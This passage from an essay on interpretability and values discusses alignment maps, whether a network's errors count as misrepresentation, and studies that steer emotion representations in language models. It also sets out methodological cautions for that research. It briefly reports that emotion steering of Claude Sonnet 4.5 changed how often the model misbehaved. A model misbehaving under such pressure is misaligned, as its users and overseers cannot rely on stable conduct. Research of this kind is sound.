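Prediction also doesn't settle how to treat mistakes. Suppose a network solves the picture task except for one pair of pictures, which it always gets wrong. We could say that it uses the simple algorithm and misrepresents that pair. We could also say that it uses a more complicated algorithm with the exception built in, which fits the network perfectly and involves no misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues observe that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer the less accurate description. They suggest we might prefer it because a simpler algorithm may predict new cases better, and because a larger system may treat the odd response as an error and correct it.

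The same choice arises when an adviser calls one of the donor's habits a bias. If the donor realizes they refused a good offer out of fear of a small loss, regrets it and gives the next time, the second ground supports treating λ as an error. If the donor stands by the refusal, there is no such evidence. Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate limits on maps to depend on the kind of system and the purpose of the explanation. For values, that again means choosing between predicting what people will do and helping them get what they want.

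### Changing emotion-related states in language models

Researchers can run a more direct version of the experiments on mood with language models. They can start a model from the same state many times and ask about the same choice in a hundred wordings, without the model remembering the earlier ones. They can also *steer* the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, which is as close as anyone has come to changing g directly.

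*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes a study of this kind by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found activation patterns for broad emotion concepts in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patterns were arranged roughly by how pleasant and intense the emotions are. Steering the model with them changed its preferences and how often it misbehaved.

If the model's values are the preferences it expresses, they did not stay fixed under an emotional intervention, which counts against invariance. But an expressed preference is more like the donor's decision, which also flips under anger, than like the weight w, which stays at 2. A researcher would need an alignment map for something like w to find out whether it stayed fixed under the steering.

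The researcher should first find the map in the unsteered model, using some of the wordings, and confirm that it works on the rest. The researcher should then steer the model and check whether the number that stands for w has changed. This order matters because someone who chose the map after seeing the effects of steering could pick whichever combination of activations had stayed the same, as with a + b.

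It is also uncertain what the emotion patterns represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the study's procedure for detecting emotions using only averages of *word vectors*, lists of numbers that represent each word the same way in every context. Emotions could still be detected from these averages, even on new topics. Detection also worked when the stories weren't allowed to name the emotion, because a story about anger uses angry vocabulary even without the word "angry". So detecting a pattern doesn't show that it is more than a record of which words tend to occur together. The steering results can't be explained this way, because word averages don't produce any behaviour to steer.

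Steering a model's emotion can also make its writing incoherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), pushing activations along a line from joy to anger changed the tone of the text in the intended direction, according to all three raters, who didn't know which texts were which. Text steered towards joy stayed fluent, but text steered towards anger became garbled profanity. A model in that condition might turn down a donation because it can no longer process the offer. A researcher studying its values would have to show that it could still answer factual questions about the charity.

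Intervention strength is also hard to standardise. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested nine small models, and steering moved all of them in the expected direction. But at similar settings, the rise in the target emotion's activation ranged from 17 in one model to 7,591 in another. Most of this variation came from differences in how the models' activations are spread out rather than from stronger emotion patterns. If one model kept its preferences under nominally the same strength of anger steering and another didn't, the difference might be weak evidence of how stable their values are.

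A language model's parameters normally stay the same throughout a conversation, whatever anyone tells it and however anyone steers its activations. This makes the model convenient to study but unlike a person. If any fixed rule inside the system can count as a component, the whole network meets the invariance criterion, which is the most literal form of the absorption argument. A rule that stayed fixed in a person's brain through years of news and moods would be more informative, because the brain changes as the person learns.

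Language models also learn from what people write, so a model steered towards anger may refuse to donate because angry characters in its training texts tend to refuse. The refusal would then be evidence about how people describe anger, and an angry donor could still want exactly what they want when calm.
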